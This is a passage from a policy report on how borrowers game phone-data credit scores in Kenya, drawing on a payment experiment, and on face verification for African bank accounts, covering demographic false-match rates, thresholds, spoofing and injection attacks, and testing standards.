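where *s*² is the variance of 1/*c*, about 0.14 here. The first term is the information lost by lowering the weight and the second is the distortion from gaming. A weight of 2 gives an error of 2.25. The best weight is 4/3, which gives 0.89. If both groups found the behaviour twice as easy to change, the best weight would fall to about 0.97.

The result can reverse when people who find it easy to game the score also repay reliably. Their gaming then helps predict repayment, so the best rule may give the behaviour more weight.

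### Paying people to change how they use their phones

The experiment first appeared in Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. The later title replaces "proof" with "robust", which suits the results better. The researchers worked with the Busara Center in Nairobi to recruit 1,557 adult smartphone owners, and installed an app on their phones that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, but not what anyone said or wrote. Each week the app offered a "challenge", and participants received their earnings by mobile money.

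In some weeks participants received a flat payment, so the researchers could observe their normal behaviour. In other weeks the app paid for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers set the rates at random and sometimes charged people for a behaviour instead of paying for it. They estimated *c* for each behaviour by comparing these weeks with the flat-payment weeks.

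The number of texts sent was the easiest behavior to change, responding 49 times more strongly to payment than the number of people called during working hours. The estimated *c* was 0.035 US cents for a text sent and 0.48 for a call made (a cent was worth about one shilling). By the formula above, a reward of one cent each would produce about 29 extra texts but only two extra calls. Average call length was practically impossible to change. People who rated their own technical skills as advanced found gaming only 9% easier than others did, but differences the survey did not capture were larger. The most able tenth of participants found it at least twice as easy as the least able tenth.

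In the last phase, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted that they had a certain trait, such as a high income or a high score on an intelligence test. Half of the prediction rules came from LASSO, a common statistical method that keeps only the most useful predictors. The other half came from the same method, adjusted for how hard each predictor is to game. Some participants learned only which trait the app was predicting. Others saw the whole formula and a calculator that showed how much each change in their behavior would earn.

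For income, the adjustment cut the weight on texts sent by 73% and the weight on calls made by only 13%, as the theory predicts. It also dropped incoming texts and added evening texts, which were somewhat harder to change.

### What disclosure did to accuracy

The researchers compared each payment with the amount the person should have received given their true characteristics. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) across all characteristics.

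| | Standard rule | Rule adjusted for gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour, no reward for changing it | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The adjusted rule did slightly worse than the standard rule on normal behaviour, so a lender that tested both on old data would choose the standard one. When the formula was disclosed, the adjusted rule's error was 11% smaller than the standard rule's, a statistically significant difference. The difference was small when the formula was secret and could have been due to chance.

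Secrecy made gaming harder. Participants who did not know the formula changed their behaviour in the direction it rewarded only 38.5% of the time, compared with 75.4% for those who did. A secret rule may also penalise honest applicants who try to improve their scores but lower them by guessing wrongly.

The results for income alone were weaker. The adjusted rule's error was 5% smaller after disclosure, but each version had fewer than 100 weekly observations and the difference was not significant. Participants also had little to gain from gaming the standard income rule, since a typical participant could have added only about five cents to the payment, based on the estimated costs.

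The overall figures may overstate how well the method works. In their 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight explain that they chose characteristics partly because the two kinds of rule differed enough to compare, and acknowledge that these characteristics may be more sensitive to gaming than a random selection. Errors in the early calculations also made the rules in use differ slightly from the final versions, although most should have delivered nearly all of the expected improvement.

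### How far the tasks stand in for loans

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, but the payments were similar in size to a typical Kenyan digital loan at the time, about $4.80, and the data were the kind that lenders use. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary phone owners will game a formula and that some behaviours are much easier to change than others. It is weaker evidence of how much a lender would lose.

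An honest borrower has to repay a loan, and so gains less from it than from a payment of the same size, but a fraudster who never intends to repay gains the full amount. The stakes have also grown, since the average loan implied by Mutiso's figures is about 30 times the typical loan at the time of the experiment. Participants had a week to respond to each challenge, but borrowers can learn from friends over months, and a gang can spread the work over many phones.

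How much people game a score also depends on how the reward changes with the score. The app paid a little more for each small improvement, but a loan decision usually has a threshold. Someone just below the threshold has a strong reason to game the score, while someone far below may not bother. The formula β²/*c* does not cover thresholds, so a lender would have to estimate separately how borrowers would respond.

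The experiment predicted income, intelligence and similar characteristics, not repayment. Phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in income in this fairly uniform group. Earlier research found that phone use can predict repayment, but a lender would need to repeat the experiment with its own borrowers to learn how well an adjusted credit score works.

### Giving reasons without giving away the score

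Applicants who are refused credit have a strong claim to know why. The EU's data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. Kenya's Data Protection Act restricts significant decisions made solely by machine, with exceptions, and lets people ask for a new one. But clearer reasons also make the score easier to game.

Lenders often respond by keeping the formula secret. But as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards shows, the people with the most to gain will work it out anyway, while honest applicants still won't know how they are scored.

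Björkegren and colleagues adjust the standard rule so that it still works when everyone knows it. Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The adjusted rule, when disclosed, had an error 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule, so the adjustment removed 59% of the increase in error caused by disclosure. The true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of the increase.

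That loss is probably an upper estimate for ordinary explanations, at least when the stakes are similar. Participants saw every weight and had a calculator, whereas a lender might only tell an applicant which two or three factors counted most against them. But these formulas were unusually easy to explain, with at most three behaviours each, and a commercial model with hundreds of interacting inputs would be harder to explain and adjust.

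The method also has a drawback for applicants, because behaviour that is hard to fake is often hard to improve. If a lender tells applicants that it refused them because of the average length of their calls, the reason is true but gives them no useful advice. Where possible, a lender should favour information that is hard to fake but that an honest borrower can still change, such as whether they repaid a small first loan on time.

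### When retraining makes things worse

Many companies deal with drift by retraining their models on recent data. This works when the drift has a cause unrelated to the model, such as a drought, but it can fail when people are reacting to the model itself, because they react to the new version too.

Björkegren and colleagues show this in a simulation with three behaviours. The first model's average squared error was 0.25 on its training data but 4,198 once people changed their behaviour in response. Retraining moved the weight to other behaviours, and people switched to gaming those. The error swung up and down for a thousand rounds without settling, while each new version looked accurate on its training data. The adjusted rule had an error of about 7 throughout. The researchers chose this simulation's numbers to show how bad the problem can get. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining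 performed almost as well as the adjusted rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For predictions of intelligence, it eventually did worse than no retraining.

A lender may need months to see who defaults, so four rounds could take more than a year. Independent validation of the kind South African supervisors expect would help only if the validators tested the current model on applicants who had already had time to react to it.

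Gaming can also lead a lender to refuse people it should accept. In the earlier example, suppose the threshold is 4. A trader with a true score of 5 gains 1 point from gaming and reaches 6. An applicant who is better at gaming, with a true score of 3, gains 4 points and reaches 7. The lender notices that scores have risen by 2.5 on average and raises the threshold to 6.5. It now refuses the trader, who would probably have repaid, and accepts the other applicant.

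There is little public evidence on how often African digital lenders wrongly refuse people. A lender could find out by making small loans to a random sample of those it would normally refuse. This would cost money, since many of these borrowers would default, but even a few hundred such loans would show whether the lender's cutoff score is badly wrong. The loans would also supply repayment data on people otherwise missing from the model's training data.

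### What the Central Bank of Kenya requires

Regulations from 2022 require non-bank digital lenders to hold a licence from the Central Bank of Kenya (CBK). They followed complaints about high charges, abusive debt collection and misuse of personal data, and focus on who may lend and how lenders treat customers. The number of licences has grown from 227 earlier in 2026, according to Nairobi Leo's *Topic*, to 256, according to Mutiso. But a licence is not evidence that a lender's score still predicts repayment after borrowers learn how it works.

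The CBK has also surveyed banks, microfinance institutions and digital lenders about AI. Half had adopted it, and 65% of those, or about a third of all the lenders, used it for credit scoring, according to Business Daily's *Credit risk assessment tops AI use by Kenyan lenders*. Mutiso, however, claims that models decided all 8.37 million loans. Both could be right if a few large lenders made most of the loans, or if some lenders did not count a simple scorecard as AI.

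Another report on the survey, Business Daily's *Most Kenyan banks AI-immature despite adoption*, adds that 67% of institutions were at an early stage, either only aware of AI or running small pilots. Most could not fully explain how their models reach decisions. A lender that can't explain its model fully can't give applicants proper reasons or tell which of the behaviours it rewards are easy to fake.

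In the survey, 93% of lenders asked the CBK for formal guidance on AI, and the CBK said it was finalising a guidance note, according to Business Today's *CBK sets new tone for responsible AI*. It is unclear whether the CBK has issued the note. In September 2026, The Standard ran an article by Ngugi, *Banks must seek approval before using AI to reject or approve loans*, and then changed the headline to *CBK warns banks against use of AI to reject or approve loans*. The new headline describes a warning rather than an approval requirement, so a lender should ask the CBK which applies before launching a new model.

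Other Kenyan measures come close to the problem without clearly covering it:

- **Consumer protection:** the Central Bank of Kenya's *Invitation for Comments from Public on Draft Financial Consumer Protection Framework* lists six principles, including transparency and accessible complaints handling. These would push lenders to disclose more, which makes protection against gaming more important, but none of the six is about whether a score is accurate.
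- **Data protection:** the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared in July. The commissioner's job is to protect people's information, not to protect lenders from bad models.
- **The AI bill:** a draft law would require authorisation for high-risk AI, including credit scoring, with fines of up to 5 million shillings or up to three years in prison, according to RegTech Africa's *Kenya Moves to Regulate High-Risk AI with Fines and Jail Terms*. Whether this led to a check for gaming would depend on what evidence the authority demanded.

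The CBK could use its guidance note to require each lender to list the behaviours with the most weight in its score, estimate how easily applicants could change them, and compare recent applicants with those from before the model's launch. A sudden rise in one rewarded behaviour, with no improvement in repayment, would be a warning sign. Large lenders could also pay a few hundred volunteers to try to raise their own scores. Lenders should send their scoring formula to the CBK in confidence, even if they give customers only the main reasons.

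A small lender could start with a questionnaire. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, mostly American online workers, to predict how Kenyans would change their phone use for money. The predictions were only loosely related to the measured costs (a correlation of 0.30), but they captured most of the benefit of using those costs to predict income. In a simulation with the formula disclosed, the typical error for income was $3.88 under the standard rule, $3.64 with the guessed costs and $3.59 with costs from the experiment. For intelligence, the guesses made almost no difference. A lender's own agents and customers might guess better, since they know what people in their town already do to get a bigger loan.

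## Face verification for bank and mobile-money accounts

A credit score is of little use if the person applying is not the person named on the application, so banks and mobile-money companies that open accounts remotely often use face verification, in which software compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document. Modern software is very accurate on good photos, but many algorithms wrongly match strangers far more often when both were born in West or East Africa than when both were born in Eastern Europe. Fraudsters can also try to deceive the camera or bypass it.

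### From identity card to open account

A typical application has five steps:

1. The applicant photographs an identity card. The software looks for signs of forgery and cuts out the portrait. Some systems fetch the portrait from a national database instead.
2. The applicant takes a selfie or a short video. The app should reject images that are dark, blurred or badly angled.
3. A liveness check looks for evidence that a real person is in front of the camera, sometimes by asking the applicant to turn their head.
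4. A neural network converts each face into a list of numbers and compares the two lists, which gives a similarity score.
5. If the score reaches the threshold, the software treats the two faces as the same person.

A false match occurs when the similarity score for images of two different people reaches the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when the score for two images of the same person does not. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Grother (2026) explains in *Face Recognition* that the system's owner sets the threshold as a matter of policy. Grother works at NIST, which tests face recognition algorithms from developers around the world.

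As with TB software, the face-match score is not a probability, and an update may require a new threshold. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* points out that each developer uses its own scale, which often changes between versions.

Poor images can cause both kinds of error. Grother shows that very small images of two different people can produce a high match score, and that a turned head raises both error rates. Checking image quality therefore protects the bank as well as the applicant, particularly where many customers have cheap phones.

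### Higher false-match rates for West and East Africans

In 2019, NIST reported that false-match rates were highest among West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest among Eastern Europeans. The rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, although some algorithms had much smaller gaps. False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

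The Security Industry Association (2020), an American trade group, replied that large ratios can make small numbers look alarming. It noted that, outside Somalia, nearly all comparisons between countries gave false-match rates below 1%. This should not reassure a bank, because a rate of 1% would let through 10,000 of every million impostors.

False-match rates still differed widely between groups in 2022. For each algorithm, NIST divided the false-match rate of the worst-affected group by the geometric mean for all groups. The ratio ranged from about 6 to more than 300, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*.

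The problem persists in newer results. In June 2026, Grother presented figures for an algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics, with the same threshold for every country. The table covers pairs of different men aged 20 to 35, both born in the same country.

| Country of birth | False-match rate | Compared with Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 1 |
| Kenya | About 1 in 2,700 | 9 times as high |
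| Nigeria | About 1 in 2,200 | 11 times as high |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 15 times as high |

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that these tests use high-quality portraits, and that false match rates differ because an algorithm gives some groups higher scores in general. Better lighting would therefore not close this gap. One possible cause of the higher scores is that the training images included too few people from those groups. Because the tests do not use phone selfies, a bank's own error rates could be worse.

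Older women may face even higher false-match rates. Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, says NIST found a rate of about 1 in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over, at a threshold that gives 1 in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50. Verihubs has a commercial interest, so a bank should check the rate for older women in NIST's results for the algorithm it uses.

Differences in false positive rates between demographic groups depend heavily on the algorithm. NIST also tests searches, in which software compares one face with a collection. Its December 2025 results include one example in which false positives were about 19 times as common for West African women as for European women, and another in which no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

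The 19-fold difference probably understates the gap per comparison, because the collection held 27,994 Eastern European women but only 10,675 West African women. If most false positives were between women from the same region, and the software compared each pair of faces separately, the gap would be about 50-fold. This is a rough estimate, because some algorithms search in other ways.

Banks need such searches to find out whether an applicant already has an account under another name. If the false-match rate for one comparison is *f* and the bank has *N* customers, the chance that an honest new applicant wrongly matches at least one of them is

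1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

Even at a false-match rate of one in a million, a bank that compares each applicant's face with those of its 100,000 customers would wrongly flag about 9.5% of honest applicants. The bank would need a much stricter threshold for this search than for the selfie check, or enough staff to review the matches.

### The cost of a stricter threshold

Suppose a bank's software wrongly accepts one impostor attempt in 100,000, or 10 in a million. If the rate were ten times as high when impostors pose as people from one group, the software would accept 100 in a million of those attempts. The bank could raise the match threshold to bring that group's rate down to one in 100,000. But if this increased false non-matches from 1% to 3%, the software would wrongly reject three in every 100 attempts by genuine customers instead of one.

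| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors accepted per million attempts, most customers | 10 | 1 |
| Impostors accepted per million attempts, affected group | 100 | 10 |
| Honest applicants rejected per million | 10,000 | 30,000 |

In the affected group, the stricter threshold stops 90 more of every million impostors but rejects 20,000 more of every million honest applicants. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common impostors are. With one impostor for every 1,000 honest applicants, the bank would reject those 20,000 people to prevent, on average, less than a tenth of one fraud.

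Organised fraud changes the calculation. A gang with 1,000 stolen identity cards belonging to young Ghanaian men could try one member's face against all of them. At the Ghanaian rate in the table above, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − 1/1,550)^1,000 ≈ 48%,

compared with about 4% at the Polish rate. These are approximations, because some faces resemble more people than others do. A liveness check would not help, since the gang member is a real person in front of the camera. The bank would do better to limit how many identities anyone can try from one phone.

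Unlike a global company, a bank in Accra or Lagos can also set a threshold that suits most of its customers. NIST notes that a system normally uses one threshold for everybody because it cannot adjust to the person in the photo. But if nearly all of a bank's customers were born in Ghana, it can set that threshold using Ghanaian faces. The bank would still get more false non-matches, unless it chose an algorithm that separates those faces better.

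False non-matches also affect some people more than others. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, according to NIST, and a badly placed camera can affect very tall or short people. Old photos can cause false non-matches too. Grother reports that a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm, searching 1.6 million border photos, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose earlier photo was taken ten years before, in their early teens. Comparing a selfie with one card is easier than such a search, but a young adult with a childhood photo on file may still need another way to prove who they are.

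A stricter threshold is also of limited use for telling identical twins apart. Grother shows that identical twins, when compared with each other, tend to score above a threshold that rejects nearly all other impostors, and estimates that 0.5% of people in West Africa are identical twins. To verify a twin, a bank needs evidence other than the face, such as a fingerprint or a code sent to a registered phone.

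### Fakes in front of the camera and behind it

A fraudster can impersonate a victim without resembling them by holding up a printed photo, playing a video on another screen or wearing a mask. Specialists call this a presentation attack because the fraudster presents a fake to a camera that is working normally. Photos of victims are easy to find on social media or copy from an identity card.

In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds false images or video directly into the software. The app may receive a sharp, well-lit face that no camera recorded. Defences include checking that the app is unaltered, that the video comes from the phone's real camera and that nobody has changed it on the way to the bank.

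Either attack can use a deepfake, an artificial video or image that imitates a person. The attacker can play it on a screen in front of the phone or inject it. A supplier that advertises "deepfake detection" should explain which route it has tested, because a product that detects the glare and edges of a screen may fail against injected video, which has neither.

The photo on an identity card can also be a morph, a portrait that blends two people's faces so that both may match it. Grother warns that countries are vulnerable to morphs when they let applicants supply their own document photos. Software can detect morphs more reliably when it can compare the portrait with a live image. A remote application provides a live image, but an ordinary face comparison may still accept either person.

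### What a test certificate covers

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the main standard for testing defences against presentation attacks. It sets out methods for testing and reporting results, and classifies known types of attack (ISO/IEC, 2023). It covers only attacks at the capture device, so it does not address injected video or the security of the system as a whole.

The standard describes how to measure performance but sets no pass mark. When a supplier says its product "passed", a laboratory, certification scheme or buyer set the pass mark. A bank should ask for the test report, which should show the software version, the kinds of fake used and the number of attempts.

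If a laboratory makes 300 attempts with fakes and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, a fraudster who could try 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, if the attempts were independent. A good test result is therefore much more useful to a bank that limits retries.

A liveness check could also stop every fake by rejecting nearly everyone. The 2023 edition of the standard addresses this with a measure that adds the rate of accepted attacks to the rate of rejected honest users, according to ID R&D, a supplier of such software. A bank still needs both rates, because a product that accepts 6% of attacks and rejects 1% of honest users scores the same as one that accepts 1% and rejects 6%.

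In 2024, CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification that describes types of injection attack and how to evaluate defences against them. A technical specification is more provisional than a full European standard. ISO and IEC have been working on an international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456. A laboratory can only test for attacks it knows about, so a pass can become outdated quickly as tools for making and injecting video improve.

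ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, covers whether the software works equally well for different groups, which neither kind of attack test measures. NIST reports that the standard requires two summary measures. The first is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when error rates are more equal. The second is the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all groups' error rates.

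For the four countries in the table above, the geometric mean is about 1 in 3,900 and the worst rate is 1 in 1,550, so the second measure is about 2.5. Without Poland, this measure falls to about 1.4, although the error rates for Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya are unchanged. A low figure can also mean that the software is equally bad for everyone. An African bank therefore needs the error rate for each group as well as the summary measure.

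### Deepfake fraud and the evidence from Africa

Many published figures on deepfake fraud in Africa come from companies that sell identity checks and gain business when people worry about fraud. These companies can count only the attempts they detect, and a rise in that count may simply mean that they have more customers or better detection.

Official sources provide better evidence that criminals use deepfakes than of how often deepfakes defeat face checks. South Africa's central bank and the FSCA have warned the public about fake videos of well-known people promoting investments. These videos trick customers into sending money themselves, so a better selfie check would not stop this fraud. The country's 86% rise in reported digital banking fraud covers every kind of such fraud, so it does not measure the use of deepfakes.

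Face verification also cannot stop people from opening accounts in their own names and handing them to criminals. The card is genuine and its real owner passes the face and liveness checks, so the bank has to rely on transaction monitoring to detect misuse of the account. To estimate how much fraud better face checks would prevent, a central bank should ask banks to record whether each case involved a stolen card, a fake shown to the camera, injected video or a willing account holder.

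### South Africa's population register

South Africa's Department of Home Affairs runs a service that lets banks check customers' details, including their fingerprints or faces, against the national population register. When the department launched an upgraded version in 2025, it said that more than half of the checks on the old version had failed and that the new error rate was below 1%. These self-reported figures seem to describe the reliability of the whole service, including checks that got no answer, so they are not false non-match rates.

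The upgrade raised the price of an immediate check from 15 cents to R10 from July 2025, while a check in an off-peak batch cost R1. A bank that serves poor customers may be tempted to open accounts first and check the customers overnight. That could be a reasonable compromise if the bank keeps each account's limits very low until the result arrives.

Face verification cannot correct a problem in the identity register, however accurate the comparison is. In January 2024, the High Court in Pretoria ruled that Home Affairs had acted unconstitutionally by blocking people's identity numbers without a fair procedure. Someone whose number is blocked can be shut out of banking.

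People whom the remote check rejects generally have to go to a branch with their documents, and if the register is wrong, to a Home Affairs office. This is a poor fallback for someone who lives hours away, and a weak one if branch staff only look at the same photo again. Grother finds that algorithms are far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when staff are tired, untrained or short of time. Staff should use different evidence, such as fingerprints or a second document, and should be able to send errors in the register to someone who can fix them.

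### Tests a central bank could require

A central bank could ask every bank and mobile-money company that uses face verification for four sets of results:

- false-match and false-non-match rates on local faces, with ordinary local phones and the threshold actually in use
- a test against presentation attacks under ISO/IEC 30107-3, with the rate at which the software rejects honest users
- a test of the complete app against injection attacks, for example under CEN/TS 18099
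- error rates by age, sex and region of origin under ISO/IEC 19795-10

The first of these is the hardest for a small company, because measuring a false match rate of one in 100,000 takes a great many comparisons. Even if a test of 300,000 independent comparisons found no false match, the true rate could still be about one in 100,000. Companies could share a test, with the central bank or the national identity authority holding the photos under strict privacy controls and keeping them from suppliers. NIST's results are free and would help companies choose an algorithm, but NIST does not certify products, and the version a bank buys may differ from the one NIST tested.

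The tests should be repeated after major updates, but the cost of testing should not discourage companies from updating. Grother ran several algorithms on two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 gave strong matches. A bank that keeps an old algorithm because it once passed a test may reject customers whom a newer one would recognise.

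Nigeria requires a bank verification number or national identity number for every individual's bank account or mobile wallet, and Ghana's central bank has accepted only the national Ghana Card as identification since July 2022. These rules specify which identification a company must check, but they do not set a maximum error rate for face comparisons.

Some broader rules come closer to requiring the four biometric tests. The yearly model tests in Nigeria's anti-money-laundering standard could cover a face check if it is part of an anti-money-laundering system. The simulated attacks in South Africa's cybersecurity standard could include injected video. It is unclear whether any African central bank requires the four tests by name.

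Central banks should also regulate the fallback for applicants who fail face verification. They could require companies to offer these applicants another way to prove their identity at no charge, decide within a few days and report how many people they reject by each method. Nigeria already allows accounts with lower limits for customers who provide less proof of identity. A similar account would let a rejected applicant receive wages or a small transfer while staff check the evidence, and would limit what an impostor could steal if staff made a mistake.
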